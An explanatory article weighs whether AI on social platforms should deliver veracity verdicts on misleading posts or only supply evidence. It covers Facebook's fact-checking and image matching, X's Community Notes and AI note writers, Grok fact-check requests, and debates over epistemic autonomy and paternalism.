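# Automated misinformation flagging on social platforms: AI verdicts or AI assistance for readers

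## How social platforms flag misleading posts and where AI comes in

Automated misinformation flagging uses software to find and act on social platform posts that may mislead people. The software may pass a post to a human checker, look up evidence, draft a correction, or tell readers outright that a claim is false. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* lists three main routes for correcting misinformation at scale: professional fact-checkers, enforcement by the platform, and the crowd of users. AI is now used in all three, and the dispute is over how much of the final decision it should make.

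### The terms, on one example

In the summer of 2018, a security camera clip spread across several social networks. It showed a man in a white robe and headscarf spitting in the face of a woman at a reception desk. The caption described him as a Saudi in a London hospital. According to *The Hunt for False News*, a series on Facebook's company blog (Woodford, 2018), the news agency AFP found that the footage was real but came from a veterinary hospital in Kuwait in 2017.

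A *veracity verdict* is a conclusion, shown to readers, about whether a claim is true, false or misleading. For this clip it might be "False: this did not happen in London." A *signal* is information readers can use to reach their own conclusion, such as the date of the earliest known upload or a link to the original Kuwaiti footage. A *flag* is any mark, by a person or a machine, that a post may be misleading, whether or not readers see it. A flag that the platform shows to readers, on or beside the post, is also a *label*.

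Flagging can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is an accurate post wrongly flagged, as when a Kuwaiti newspaper reposts the clip with the right place and date, but software marks the post as false because the pictures are identical to the London version. A *false negative* is a misleading post that the software misses, as when someone crops the London version, recaptions it in Portuguese and gets it past every check.

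How often each error happens depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of checked posts that are false or misleading. If a platform checks 1,000 posts and 20 of them are like the London clip, the base rate is 2%.

Researchers who study readers mostly care about *discernment*, the share of true items a person believes (or would share) minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes eight of ten true posts and five of ten false ones scores 30 percentage points. Suppose warning labels make this person suspicious of everything, and they now believe only six of the true posts and three of the false ones. They believe fewer false posts, but their discernment is still 30 points.

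### From outside fact-checkers to AI note writers

Facebook started its fact-checking partnerships in December 2016. In *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, Mosseri (2016) wrote that the company could not "become arbiters of truth", so it would use user reports and other signals to send suspect stories to outside organisations. If those organisations judged a story fake, Facebook would mark it as disputed, link to their explanation, and possibly show it lower in the feed. In 2018, Facebook extended its automated selection of content for fact-checking to photos and videos. By 2020, its software was attaching fact-checkers' verdicts to millions of copies of content they had already checked.

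Twitter, now X, launched a crowdsourced pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note becomes visible to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues who work on the system at X, lists Meta, TikTok and YouTube among the companies that have since adopted the approach.

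Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States and move to user-written notes, according to the Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports the company's figure of about 240 notes now published a day in the American programme, and roughly confirms it with 6,519 notes collected over the month before the midterm elections. Many of the notes added unneeded context or opinions rather than checking facts. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company is keeping its fact-checkers there during the test and not yet showing the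 notes to the public. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

According to Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026), X launched an account for its chatbot Grok in early March 2025. "@grok is this true?" became a common reply to doubtful posts. On 1 July 2025, X announced that outside developers could build AI note writers, automated accounts that propose Community Notes for human raters to judge. The announcement, reproduced in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), used the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." X accepted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. By June 2026, the largest one, which X's own team runs, was producing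 52% of the notes that X showed to everyone.

### Seven jobs for an AI, from least to most authority

Here are the jobs in order, with the London clip as the post in question.

1. Picking posts for people to check. The AI puts the clip in a fact-checker's queue.
2. Matching new posts to claims already checked. It recognises a cropped copy of the clip after AFP has published its finding.
3. Retrieving evidence. It finds the 2017 footage from Kuwait.
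4. Drafting a correction. It writes two sentences and a link, which people approve or reject.
5. Answering a user who asks. Someone types "is this true?" and the AI replies that it is not.
6. Labelling the post for everyone. The AI puts "false" on the clip, including for people who never asked.
7. Triggering reduced distribution. The platform shows the clip to fewer people because of the AI's finding.

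Picking, matching and retrieving count as assisting because a person still reaches the verdict or has already reached it. Answering, labelling and reducing distribution count as judging when the AI's own conclusion takes effect without a person intervening. Drafting has features of both. In practice, the boundaries are less clear.

Facebook's *Expanding Fact-Checking to Photos and Videos* (2018) described a model that used engagement signals, including user feedback, to guess which items might be false. After the stabbing of Brazilian presidential candidate Jair Bolsonaro in September 2018, the company's software picked out a photo that supposedly showed the attacker beside a senator. Fact-checkers at Aos Fatos then established that the photo showed a different man in a different city, so nobody had to rely on the software to judge whether the claim was true.

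The choice of which posts an AI note writer checks still matters. X sorts candidate posts for AI note writers into four feeds, according to how strongly users have signalled doubt. In June 2026, the smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day and contained 24.3% of the posts on which a human-written note went public. The largest averaged 24,389 posts a day and contained 73.4% of them. The largest feed therefore had 57 times as many posts as the smallest, but only about three times as many with a public human-written note. If those notes are a fair stand-in for misleading posts, such posts are about a nineteenth as common in the largest feed as in the smallest. X's own AI writer therefore runs a second filter, which discards about 83% of the largest feed, including roughly a quarter of the posts there that people had successfully noted. Human contributors can still write notes on the posts this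 filter drops.

Matching produced the biggest numbers in Facebook's programme. In April 2020, the company put warnings on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on around 7,500 articles by fact-checkers, according to Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020). That is more than 6,000 warnings per article. Meta's American notes programme produced a little over 50,000 notes in its first year and a half, according to company figures cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). The two counts aren't directly comparable because Facebook counted every copy, but copies are most of the problem once a false image spreads widely.

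The software, called SimSearchNet, converts each uploaded image into a compact numerical representation and compares it with a database of images that fact-checkers have rated false. If two images are similar enough, the new one gets the old one's warning. The matching threshold must be loose enough to catch a screenshot of a false image, which has the same content but different pixels. If it is too loose, however, it will also flag harmless images, such as an example from Facebook that looked almost identical to a false image but had a harmless banner in place of the false claim. The company described the precision of a later version as extremely high but gave no figure.

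Text is harder to match than images. "Masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe" make the same claim in almost entirely different words, while a small edit can turn a false sentence into a true one. According to Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020), the company applied the warning automatically to near-exact copies of an image but sent suspected rewordings back to fact-checkers for review. That seems the right place to draw the line between assisting and judging, because recognising a copy extends a human verdict to a new post, whereas deciding that a differently worded post makes the same claim requires an interpretation that no fact-checker has yet made.

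The matching also missed some posts. *Five days of Facebook fact checking*, an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, found 23 instances of a meme that blamed "other Black kids" for the murder of a Black teenager in Chicago. The Associated Press had already reported that the investigation was still open, but Facebook's software had not connected other versions of the meme to that check.

Fact-checkers long retrieved evidence by hand, using reverse image searches and checking when and where photos were taken. X's AI writer now searches the web and X itself, and a separate check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited source. A draft can tell readers that footage is out of context only if the source contains exactly the same footage. For the London clip, a similar hospital scene from Kuwait would not be enough. An AI that stopped after retrieval and simply gave readers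 the older footage would be supplying a signal.

An AI must conclude that a post needs correcting before it can write a correction. X's developer interface requires every proposed note to include a source link and classify the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading. The AI has therefore reached a verdict by the time it submits a note, but it cannot publish the note itself. It can also decline to write one when the evidence is too weak, which is called *abstention*. Since February 2026, X has offered a variant called Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and contributors rate it and suggest changes that Grok may include in a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports 19,146 such versions in the first three months.

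An AI-drafted note can do harm even if it is never approved. In October 2025, an AI note writer proposed a note that wrongly dated a current MSNBC clip of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it. Screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

When a user asks a chatbot "is this true?", it could assist by replying with three links and no opinion. But the question invites a verdict, and no rater reviews the reply before the user reads it. The limit on the AI's authority here is that it replies only when someone asks.

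A label reaches everyone who sees the post. Facebook reported in 2020 that people who saw one of its warnings did not go on to view the content 95% of the time. It is hard to say how much of that the warnings caused without knowing how many people would have skipped the same posts anyway, but a warning that covers a post clearly does more than add a note to it. Facebook's matching software attached these warnings based on verdicts that people had reached. An AI that both reached the verdicts and attached the warnings would have considerably more power than that software.

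**Reducing distribution.** This job comes last because readers can argue with a label they see but can't notice a post that never reaches them. Facebook lowered the London clip in its feed only after a person at AFP had rated it false. A platform can also lower a story without a verdict from a person or a machine. In 2016 Mosseri described a test in which Facebook would look for articles that people became much less likely to share after reading them, and treat this as a hint for ranking that the article had misled them.

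### Labels about truth and labels about origin

Platforms also label how a post was made, which is separate from whether it is true. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Michael O'Herlihy, X's head of brand safety, presented a test of automatic labels that tell readers whether and how a post's creator used AI. The labels also give more detail on why X's system flagged the post, so that creators can dispute mistakes, and X hopes to train its detection on their feedback. A month earlier, YouTube had introduced labels for AI-generated music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*).

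An origin label can tell readers whether a post was made with AI, but not whether it is misleading. Even a perfect AI detector would leave the misleading London clip unmarked, because a real camera recorded a real man, and would mark an AI-made animation that correctly explains how a vaccine works.

Whether a post was made with AI bears directly on whether it is misleading when the claim is about the post's origin. If someone posts a generated picture of a flood as a news photograph, a "made with AI" label settles most of the matter. In other cases, the label is one fact among several that a reader might weigh. Readers may give it more weight than that. Hutchinson expects people to be less willing to reshare a post with an AI tag, and that reluctance would affect an accurate animation as much as the fake flood picture. Wrongly labeling a post's origin is also a different error from wrongly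 flagging a true post as false. A photographer whose genuine picture gets an AI tag has a complaint even if the tag doesn't cover the caption's accuracy.

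## The case for letting AI say what is false

Supporters of AI verdicts point out that people check few posts and check them late. If software can reach a sound conclusion in a minute, for a cent or two, they see little reason to keep it from readers. The R Street Institute, in *Fact Checking in the Age of AI*, writes of "collapsing the cost of the fact-check" and expects users to have personal agents that check claims without waiting for a newsroom. *Veracity* (2025), which presents an open-source fact-checking tool, calls for an "AI Steward" to help people filter out false information and cites studies in which AI was more accurate than human fact-checkers.

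A platform could show an AI's verdict only to users who ask for one, roughly as X does with Grok, or it could have the AI check every post and label the false ones for everyone. The usual arguments for AI verdicts do not all support the same version.

### Volume and speed

Professional fact-checkers miss many rumours even when paying close attention. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, took 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours from Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections and searched Google for a fact-check of each. They found one for 63 rumours, or 47%. They counted only outlets that a ratings site considered unbiased and highly credible, so the true figure was probably somewhat higher. The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared. On average, 79% of the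 posts spreading a rumour had already appeared by the time it was fact-checked.

Community Notes are faster but still slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that earlier studies found notes appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% displayed a note. Many of the others needed no correction, but even among the posts Grok judged false, only 7.0% had one. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds.

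Some of this gap comes from how X selects notes, which X could change without letting AI give verdicts. Laprevotte proposes a looser publication rule and tests it in a replay of X's data. Under that rule, 35,945 more notes would have been published. But the notes that X published anyway would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier, so most of the delay would remain.

Answering on request doesn't close the gap either. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025. The median request to verify something came six hours after the post. That was about 15 hours before the median helpful note, but many people had already seen the post, and the median Grok reply got 44 views. Volume and speed are therefore reasons to check posts unprompted and label them for everyone. A platform could also check a post for all readers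 once enough people have asked about it. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, describes a public tracker built on the similar idea that many "is this true?" replies are a good sign of viral misinformation, whatever Grok answers.

Speed matters most during breaking news, when the least evidence is available. Mantzarlis reports that Grok confidently gave users false answers about US strikes on Iran, the killing of Alex Pretti and the attack at Bondi Beach. The R Street Institute concedes that in such moments "authoritative sources often do not exist yet". The argument from speed is much stronger for old footage with a new caption, like the hospital clip from Kuwait, because the evidence against it already exists when it is posted.

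### What a cheap check consists of

*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes a system that checks a claim paired with a picture for an average of $0.013 in model fees, plus $0.003 for a reverse image search. Checking all 24,389 posts in the largest of X's daily feeds for AI note writers would cost about $390 a day. That price is for batch processing, which returns answers later, so a platform that wanted replies within a minute would pay more. The system came third in its competition, giving the right verdict with adequate evidence on 35% of claims, compared with 55% for the winner, and Ullrich and Drchal intend it to assist users rather than replace a fact-checker. But even at ten times the price per post, a platform would pay less than $4,000 a day.

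Most systems follow the broad sequence listed in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026): find claims worth checking, see whether someone has already checked them, gather evidence, verify, and explain. In *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a more detailed version for posts with images.

A case from Caulfield's *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) serves as a worked example. An X account posted two pictures of the wrestler and actor John Cena and said he had worn a red floral dress in public. The steps here follow the general order, and the findings come from the answer Caulfield's AI agent gave.

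The software first has to find a claim that evidence could settle, such as "he wore this dress in public", rather than an opinion like "he looks ridiculous". It then splits the claim into parts: is the man Cena, was the dress in the original photograph, and where was he? Ullrich and Drchal have the model write up to ten questions that together cover everything needed to check the claim. If a fact-checker has already examined the picture, little work remains after this step.

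Otherwise the system that Xu and colleagues built turns the questions into web searches, discards irrelevant results, and labels each remaining source reliable, unreliable, satire or unsure. A separate reverse image search looks for earlier copies of the picture and sorts the results into near-duplicates, other pictures of the same event, and unrelated images.

For the Cena picture, the agent found a photo agency's picture that the newspaper *PerthNow* published on 11 February 2023. It shows Cena on the Melbourne set of the film *Ricky Stanicky* in a black T-shirt, checked miniskirt, stockings and lace-up heeled boots. In both versions he holds the same paper and looks in the same direction, and the truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on the wall line up. The earlier version is dated and can be traced to a newspaper and a photo agency, whereas the later one comes from an account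 that was already wrong about where Cena was. The agent concluded that the dress and the shoes were added later.

A search for an image's first appearance can find only the earliest copy available to it. Ullrich and Drchal could not retrieve most Facebook and Instagram posts, and Google's image search often returned nothing for older claims. If the agent had been unable to retrieve the *PerthNow* frame, it would have needed other evidence or had to abstain.

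In the system from Xu and colleagues, the model rates its confidence in its verdict from 1 to 5. If the score is low, it searches again, and if the evidence still falls short, it can answer "unproven". Finally, it explains the verdict and cites a source for each finding. The agent's answer on Cena gave the conclusion first and then the matching details, which a reader can confirm by opening the two pictures.

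Most of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, only the text of each post, and it classified 31% correctly. With the evidence that human fact-checkers had cited, it classified about 85% correctly. But the fact-checkers had chosen that evidence knowing which verdict it supported, and a live system has to find it unaided.

### Caulfield's overnight test

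Mike Caulfield has spent about a decade teaching people to check claims for themselves. Hundreds of universities use his SIFT method (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, trace the claim). In March 2025 he released an AI prompt for researching claims, which his projects page describes as "leaving conclusions to the researcher". Earlier in 2026, in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he still advised students to get "organized and sourced information, not answers" from AI.

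*Manual fact-checking is over* appeared on 23 November 2026. Caulfield tuned his agent on a couple of hundred examples, then ran it unattended overnight on 82 photos newly collected from X. He judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". Many of the checks relied on older human fact-checks of the same or similar pictures, but others required new investigation.

One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the game *San Andreas* together in 2004. The agent noticed green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops in June 2005. The photo could still have been genuine with the wrong year, but the agent also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, which rules out a shared childhood outing in any year.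 The picture carried SynthID, a hidden watermark that marks AI-made images, but the agent could not read it and reached its conclusion without it.

Caulfield now predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. This is a change of view, because his earlier tools had AI gather material so that a person could reach a conclusion, while his new agent reaches the conclusion itself and a person checks it. However, SIFT is for students and the agent is for professionals. He also writes that the agent's output "requires human validation", and he does not ask platforms to show readers unreviewed verdicts. His change of mind is good evidence that AI conclusions are now worth an expert's time, but much weaker evidence for automatic labels.

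A self-run test like this can show that a kind of check is possible, since anyone can follow the links in the printed examples and see that the reasoning holds up. But it doesn't establish how often the agent is wrong, because Caulfield built the agent, judged its answers and picked which ones to print, and he gives no count of errors. Even a perfect score would leave a fair amount of doubt, since a system that errs 3.6% of the time would still get 82 random photos in a row right about one time in twenty. A stronger test would have fact-checkers examine the same photos without seeing the agent's answers, and would count the accurate posts it called false separately from the false posts it missed.

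### One procedure for every language and topic

Human checkers choose what to check, and they cover some topics more than others. In the 2022 election study, they covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 6 of 32 about people being kept from voting. Among the posts that Wack and Warren studied, about 22% of those on health had at least one proposed note, compared with 11% of those on sports or the economy. Community Notes also lean towards English, while more than half of the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected were in other languages. An AI could apply the same procedure to all of these posts.

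AI might not identify false claims equally well across languages and types of question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that in February 2026, researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 same-day news questions across six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots scored above 90%, but accuracy was lower in Hindi, the fourth most common language among requests to Grok. Performance also fell sharply when a question rested on a slightly wrong premise. This is especially worrying for fact-checking because misleading posts often contain a similar error, such as a real clip labeled with the wrong city. However, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

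A single model can also give different verdicts on the same claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 300 real claims with prepared evidence. The model got 186 right in a single reading, and 196 when the researchers asked it five times with the evidence in a different order and took the majority answer. The order of the evidence should make no difference, but evidently it sometimes did. Because checks are cheap, a platform can afford to run each one several times.

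One argument for checking every post is consistency. If the AI checks posts only on request, whoever asks chooses the targets. Someone who wants to embarrass a politician can question every post that politician makes and none from that politician's opponents.

### What users ask for

Tens of thousands of X users ask Grok for a fact-check every day, according to Mantzarlis. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. But 77% of the users in Bobek and colleagues' sample called on Grok only once, for any purpose. Wack and Warren sorted the requests they collected with a language model, which classed about a quarter as rhetorical or containing no real question, such as replies meant to mock the poster.

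Someone who asks for a verdict has chosen to hear one, which is a good reason to answer them. That reason does not apply to the much larger number of people who scroll past the same post without asking.

The requests also show that readers need confirmation of accurate posts, which human systems hardly provide. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Where Perplexity could reach an answer on a sample of these posts, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones, so the even split is probably about right. Professional fact-checkers rate only about 8% of the claims they publish on as true. X's contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample as not misleading, but X displayed none of them because its code bars such notes. A reader who doubts an accurate post therefore gets almost no help except from the chatbot.

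The best argument for verdicts may be that withholding a conclusion can mislead. Suppose a platform puts the London caption next to AFP's finding about Kuwait and adds no conclusion. Some readers will think the question is open, even though the original footage supports AFP's finding and the London claim has only a caption behind it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI's "unsure" answer did not have a neutral effect on readers, though the experiment also found that AI fact-checks didn't improve readers' discernment.

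Anyone shown the Kuwaiti footage will probably draw the right conclusion about the hospital clip unaided, as a critic could point out, but a reader with ten accurate sources on vaccine side effects may still have no idea how to weigh them. The more expertise it takes to see that a question is settled, the more a reader loses when nobody says so. This argument applies only to questions that really are settled, so it supports an AI that can answer "true" as well as "false" and that abstains when the evidence is insufficient.

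### Two categories, a scale, or no verdict

A simple verdict of true or false is clear. Wack and Warren had two people classify 100 of Grok's replies. When both people chose true or false, they agreed 99% of the time. Across all four categories, including "mixed" and "declined", agreement fell to 84%.

Many posts aren't simply true or false, though. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered about. The fact-checking site PolitiFact uses six ratings, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested whether 15 models could pick the right one for more than 6,000 claims. A model can get all the facts right and still be one rating off. But coarser scales lose information. Xu and colleagues reduced more than ten ratings from the fact-checking site Snopes to five, which put "mostly true" and "mostly false" in the same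 category.

A verdict on each part of a post avoids some of this. One post in Caulfield's test showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened and said that the brace caused his death. After Caulfield added a watermark check by hand, the answer had three parts: someone had made or edited the picture with AI, Kennedy did wear a brace, and its role in his death is disputed. A single verdict of "false" or "half true" would have left out these distinctions. The argument about settled matters fits this format best because the AI can state the first two conclusions firmly and leave the third open.

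Some supporters would also show readers how confident the AI is. A confidence score is useful inside the software, where it can trigger another search, but showing it to readers is riskier. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence is not a reliable signal, so a model that reports 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time.

Abstaining can also reduce the number of claims a model gets right. In an experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, a small model got 186 of 300 claims right, while a larger model from the same family got only 156 right because it abstained far more often. The larger model was no more accurate when it did decide. The researchers also tried a stricter procedure in which two AI roles proposed findings with quotations, code checked that the quotations were genuine, and another AI role judged each finding without knowing which side it was meant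 to support. It abstained on almost half the claims, and 77% to 81% of its verdicts were correct.

When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the systems still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims, perhaps partly from memory. These were all fairly small open-weight models, and the strongest current ones may well do better. A platform would need to know how many posts its AI declines to judge and how often it is wrong about the rest. If an AI abstains on half the posts it checks, those posts still have to wait for people, which is the problem AI was supposed to solve in the argument from volume.

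## The case for AI that only supplies evidence and context

Some critics of AI verdicts want AI never to judge posts, only to show readers what it found. The software would put older footage or a missing statistic beside the post, and readers would draw their own conclusions. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris takes a related position in a book on misinformation, arguing that some content moderation makes threats to knowledge worse and proposing forms that strengthen people's own capacity to judge.

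The case rests on four independent arguments: many posts aren't simply true or false, readers are entitled to make up their own minds, they can check evidence in a way they can't check a bare verdict, and mistaken evidence does less harm than a mistaken verdict.

### What readers would see

If the hospital clip from Kuwait circulates again with its London caption, an AI could show any of these beside it without adding its own verdict.

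| Form of assistance | What the reader would see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | The sentences in which AFP gives the place and year | Whether AFP is right |
| Arguments on both sides | A case for London and a case for Kuwait | How much weight each deserves |
| Outlet or account rating | A reliability score for whoever posted the clip | Whether this particular post is accurate |
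| Image history | The earliest known copy, from Kuwait in 2017 | Whether an even earlier copy exists |
| Provenance record | A signed record of the file's origin and edits | Whether the caption is true |
| Link to an existing check | AFP's article | Very little, for a reader who opens it |
| Prompt to look elsewhere | A suggestion to search for other copies | Everything, for a reader who doesn't search |

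The right form of context depends on the post. Arguments on both sides make sense for a dispute over rent control, but for the hospital clip the AI would have to invent a case for London, and some readers would think the question was open. An outlet rating takes little work per post because one score covers everything the outlet publishes, but it is weak evidence about any single post, since good newspapers make mistakes and anonymous accounts sometimes get things right. A link to an existing fact-check takes readers to a human verdict, so it counts as a signal only because the AI adds no conclusion of its own.

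Provenance records, the most technical of these, are signed statements about where a file came from, which software attaches under a standard called C2PA. They are easily lost, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard markers of AI origin, so a missing label is poor evidence that a picture is real.

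LeeYouk built a feed where creators can attach their source images and prompts, explain why they used AI, and mark the regions it generated. Fifteen viewers tried the feed on posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used the disclosures to judge the posts, but they did not consistently trust what a picture showed even when they approved of its disclosure. This is sensible, because an honest account of how someone made a picture is not evidence that the event took place.

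### Posts that are not simply true or false

Suppose a politician makes five claims in one statement, two of them false, and a fact-checker rates the whole statement half true. Readers may conclude that each claim is half true. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised giving several claims a single rating, along with several other practices that are harder to fix.

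Fact-checkers also rate predictions, which can't yet be checked against events, and causal claims, on which informed people often disagree. Splitting a statement into parts doesn't always help either, because a true figure can mislead without its context. Somebody has to decide which context is right, and in politics that is often what people are disputing. Uscinski and Butler think fact-checkers do all this because they assume that facts are unambiguous. People who assume this tend to see a politician who interprets the facts differently as a liar, when the disagreement may be a genuine political one.

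Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn on outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, had generalised too far from them, and had not counted how often some of the faults occur. Her study found that fact-checkers were highly consistent with each other. She added that fact-checking is needed as long as some deception is unambiguous. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers with the same political biases would also agree with each other, and that Amazeen had ignored the points about predictions and causes.

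In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) examined a random sample of 846 ordinary fact-checks that PolitiFact published between 2007 and 2019. In 279 of them (33%), PolitiFact had put several claims under one rating. In 92 (11%), it had rated something the researchers considered uncheckable, such as Mitt Romney's statement that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain. PolitiFact rated that statement "Mostly True" after experts agreed that it could happen. At least 56% of the fact-checks had neither fault. The 11% figure is less certain than the 33%, because the researchers agreed less often about what is checkable than about what counts as several claims.

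Amazeen has the stronger argument on whether fact-checking should exist at all. The hospital is in Kuwait, not London, whatever context is chosen. But Uscinski is right that agreement is not the same as accuracy. Two fact-checkers who use the same methods can make the same mistake, and so can two AI models, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the agreement between Grok and Perplexity. One study that Nieminen and Sankari review found that fact-checkers agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods but less well on ambiguous statements. Uscinski and Butler's criticism is strongest for those ambiguous statements.

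An AI can avoid most of the trouble with compound statements by judging each part separately, and it can abstain on predictions. The remaining difficulty is with claims whose rating depends on how much an omission matters. PolitiFact's top rating requires that "nothing significant" is missing. PolitiFact gave that rating to Nancy Pelosi's claim that the House had never sued a sitting president, while noting that she understated past clashes between the House and presidents. It gave Donald Trump only "Mostly True" for saying that murders in American cities had seen their largest increase in 45 years, mainly because he left out the long decline before the rise. Nieminen and Sankari could not say whether these two ratings were consistent.

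An AI trained on such ratings would learn the raters' sense of what is significant. *Fact-checking in journalism* (Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that AI systems can replicate bias, and says fact-checkers should be open about the subjective parts of their work. For claims like Trump's, it is more honest for an AI to show the omitted decline and let readers weigh it than to pick a rating.

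Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, would extend this caution to nearly everything. They suggest that researchers call claims "epistemically suspect" or disputed rather than false, on the grounds that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim. This reasoning seems wrong. People believed the London caption because they had not seen the Kuwaiti footage, but that doesn't make the footage ambiguous.

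So the first argument applies to a minority of the claims fact-checkers take on. The share could well be higher among ordinary posts, since fact-checkers look for claims they can check and most people don't consider whether their posts can be checked.

### Whether readers should decide for themselves

Philosophers use *epistemic autonomy* to mean, roughly, thinking for oneself instead of taking other people's word. It is harder to defend than it sounds. Matheson (2022) points out in *Why Think for Yourself?* that someone who takes a question seriously should use the best available way to answer it, which is typically not their own reasoning. Few people, for example, can assess a vaccine trial better than a specialist.

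In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén rejects two arguments that thinking for oneself benefits the thinker and looks instead for a benefit to the group. Agreement among a thousand people about the Kuwaiti footage is informative if they examined it separately, but adds nothing to an AI's answer if they are all repeating that answer.

The opposing position is *epistemic paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's inquiry without their consent to make them better informed. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij defends it on the grounds that people cannot rely on themselves to improve their own thinking. In the standard example, judges keep hearsay and a defendant's past crimes from jurors, without asking them, because jurors might give such evidence too much weight.

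Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, apply the idea to Click-Gap, which Facebook introduced in April 2019. Click-Gap compares a website's traffic from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the internet. A site that is popular only on Facebook probably has low-quality content, so Facebook shows its posts lower in the feed. Castro and colleagues ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject this treatment. They contrast it with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook filtered emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 people. Those people could reasonably object, because Facebook used them without their knowledge or permission, and mostly out of curiosity. Castro and colleagues think no one could reasonably reject Click-Gap, because most people want their beliefs to be accurate, and shielding them from false stories helps them form beliefs they would endorse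 on reflection.

This defence depends on the platform being right. Someone who wants accurate beliefs has no reason to welcome a wrong verdict. Aird, in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, adds that the governments and companies powerful enough to practise epistemic paternalism on a wide scale seem to be the ones least suited to it. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that because a person's beliefs depend on each other, interfering with the evidence on one question can distort their reasoning on another. For example, a platform that hid exaggerated stories about vaccine injuries might give readers a more accurate view of vaccines but a less accurate view of how many of their neighbours distrust vaccines.

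The strength of the argument from autonomy against AI verdicts depends on how the verdicts reach readers. It is weak when readers ask for a verdict, moderate when everyone sees a label but can still ignore it, and strong when platforms silently demote posts.

The comparison to a judge and jury also complicates the case for AI that only supplies evidence, because the judge selects the evidence that the jury sees. An AI that picks three sources for readers is somewhat like that judge, although readers, unlike jurors, can look for more.

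Some defenders of autonomy care more about improving readers' judgment than about who reaches the conclusion. Psychologists distinguish *nudges*, which steer a particular choice, from *boosts*, which build a reusable skill. Caulfield's SIFT method is a boost. A warning that makes someone hesitate before sharing the London clip is a nudge, and it doesn't help them judge the next clip if that one arrives without a warning.

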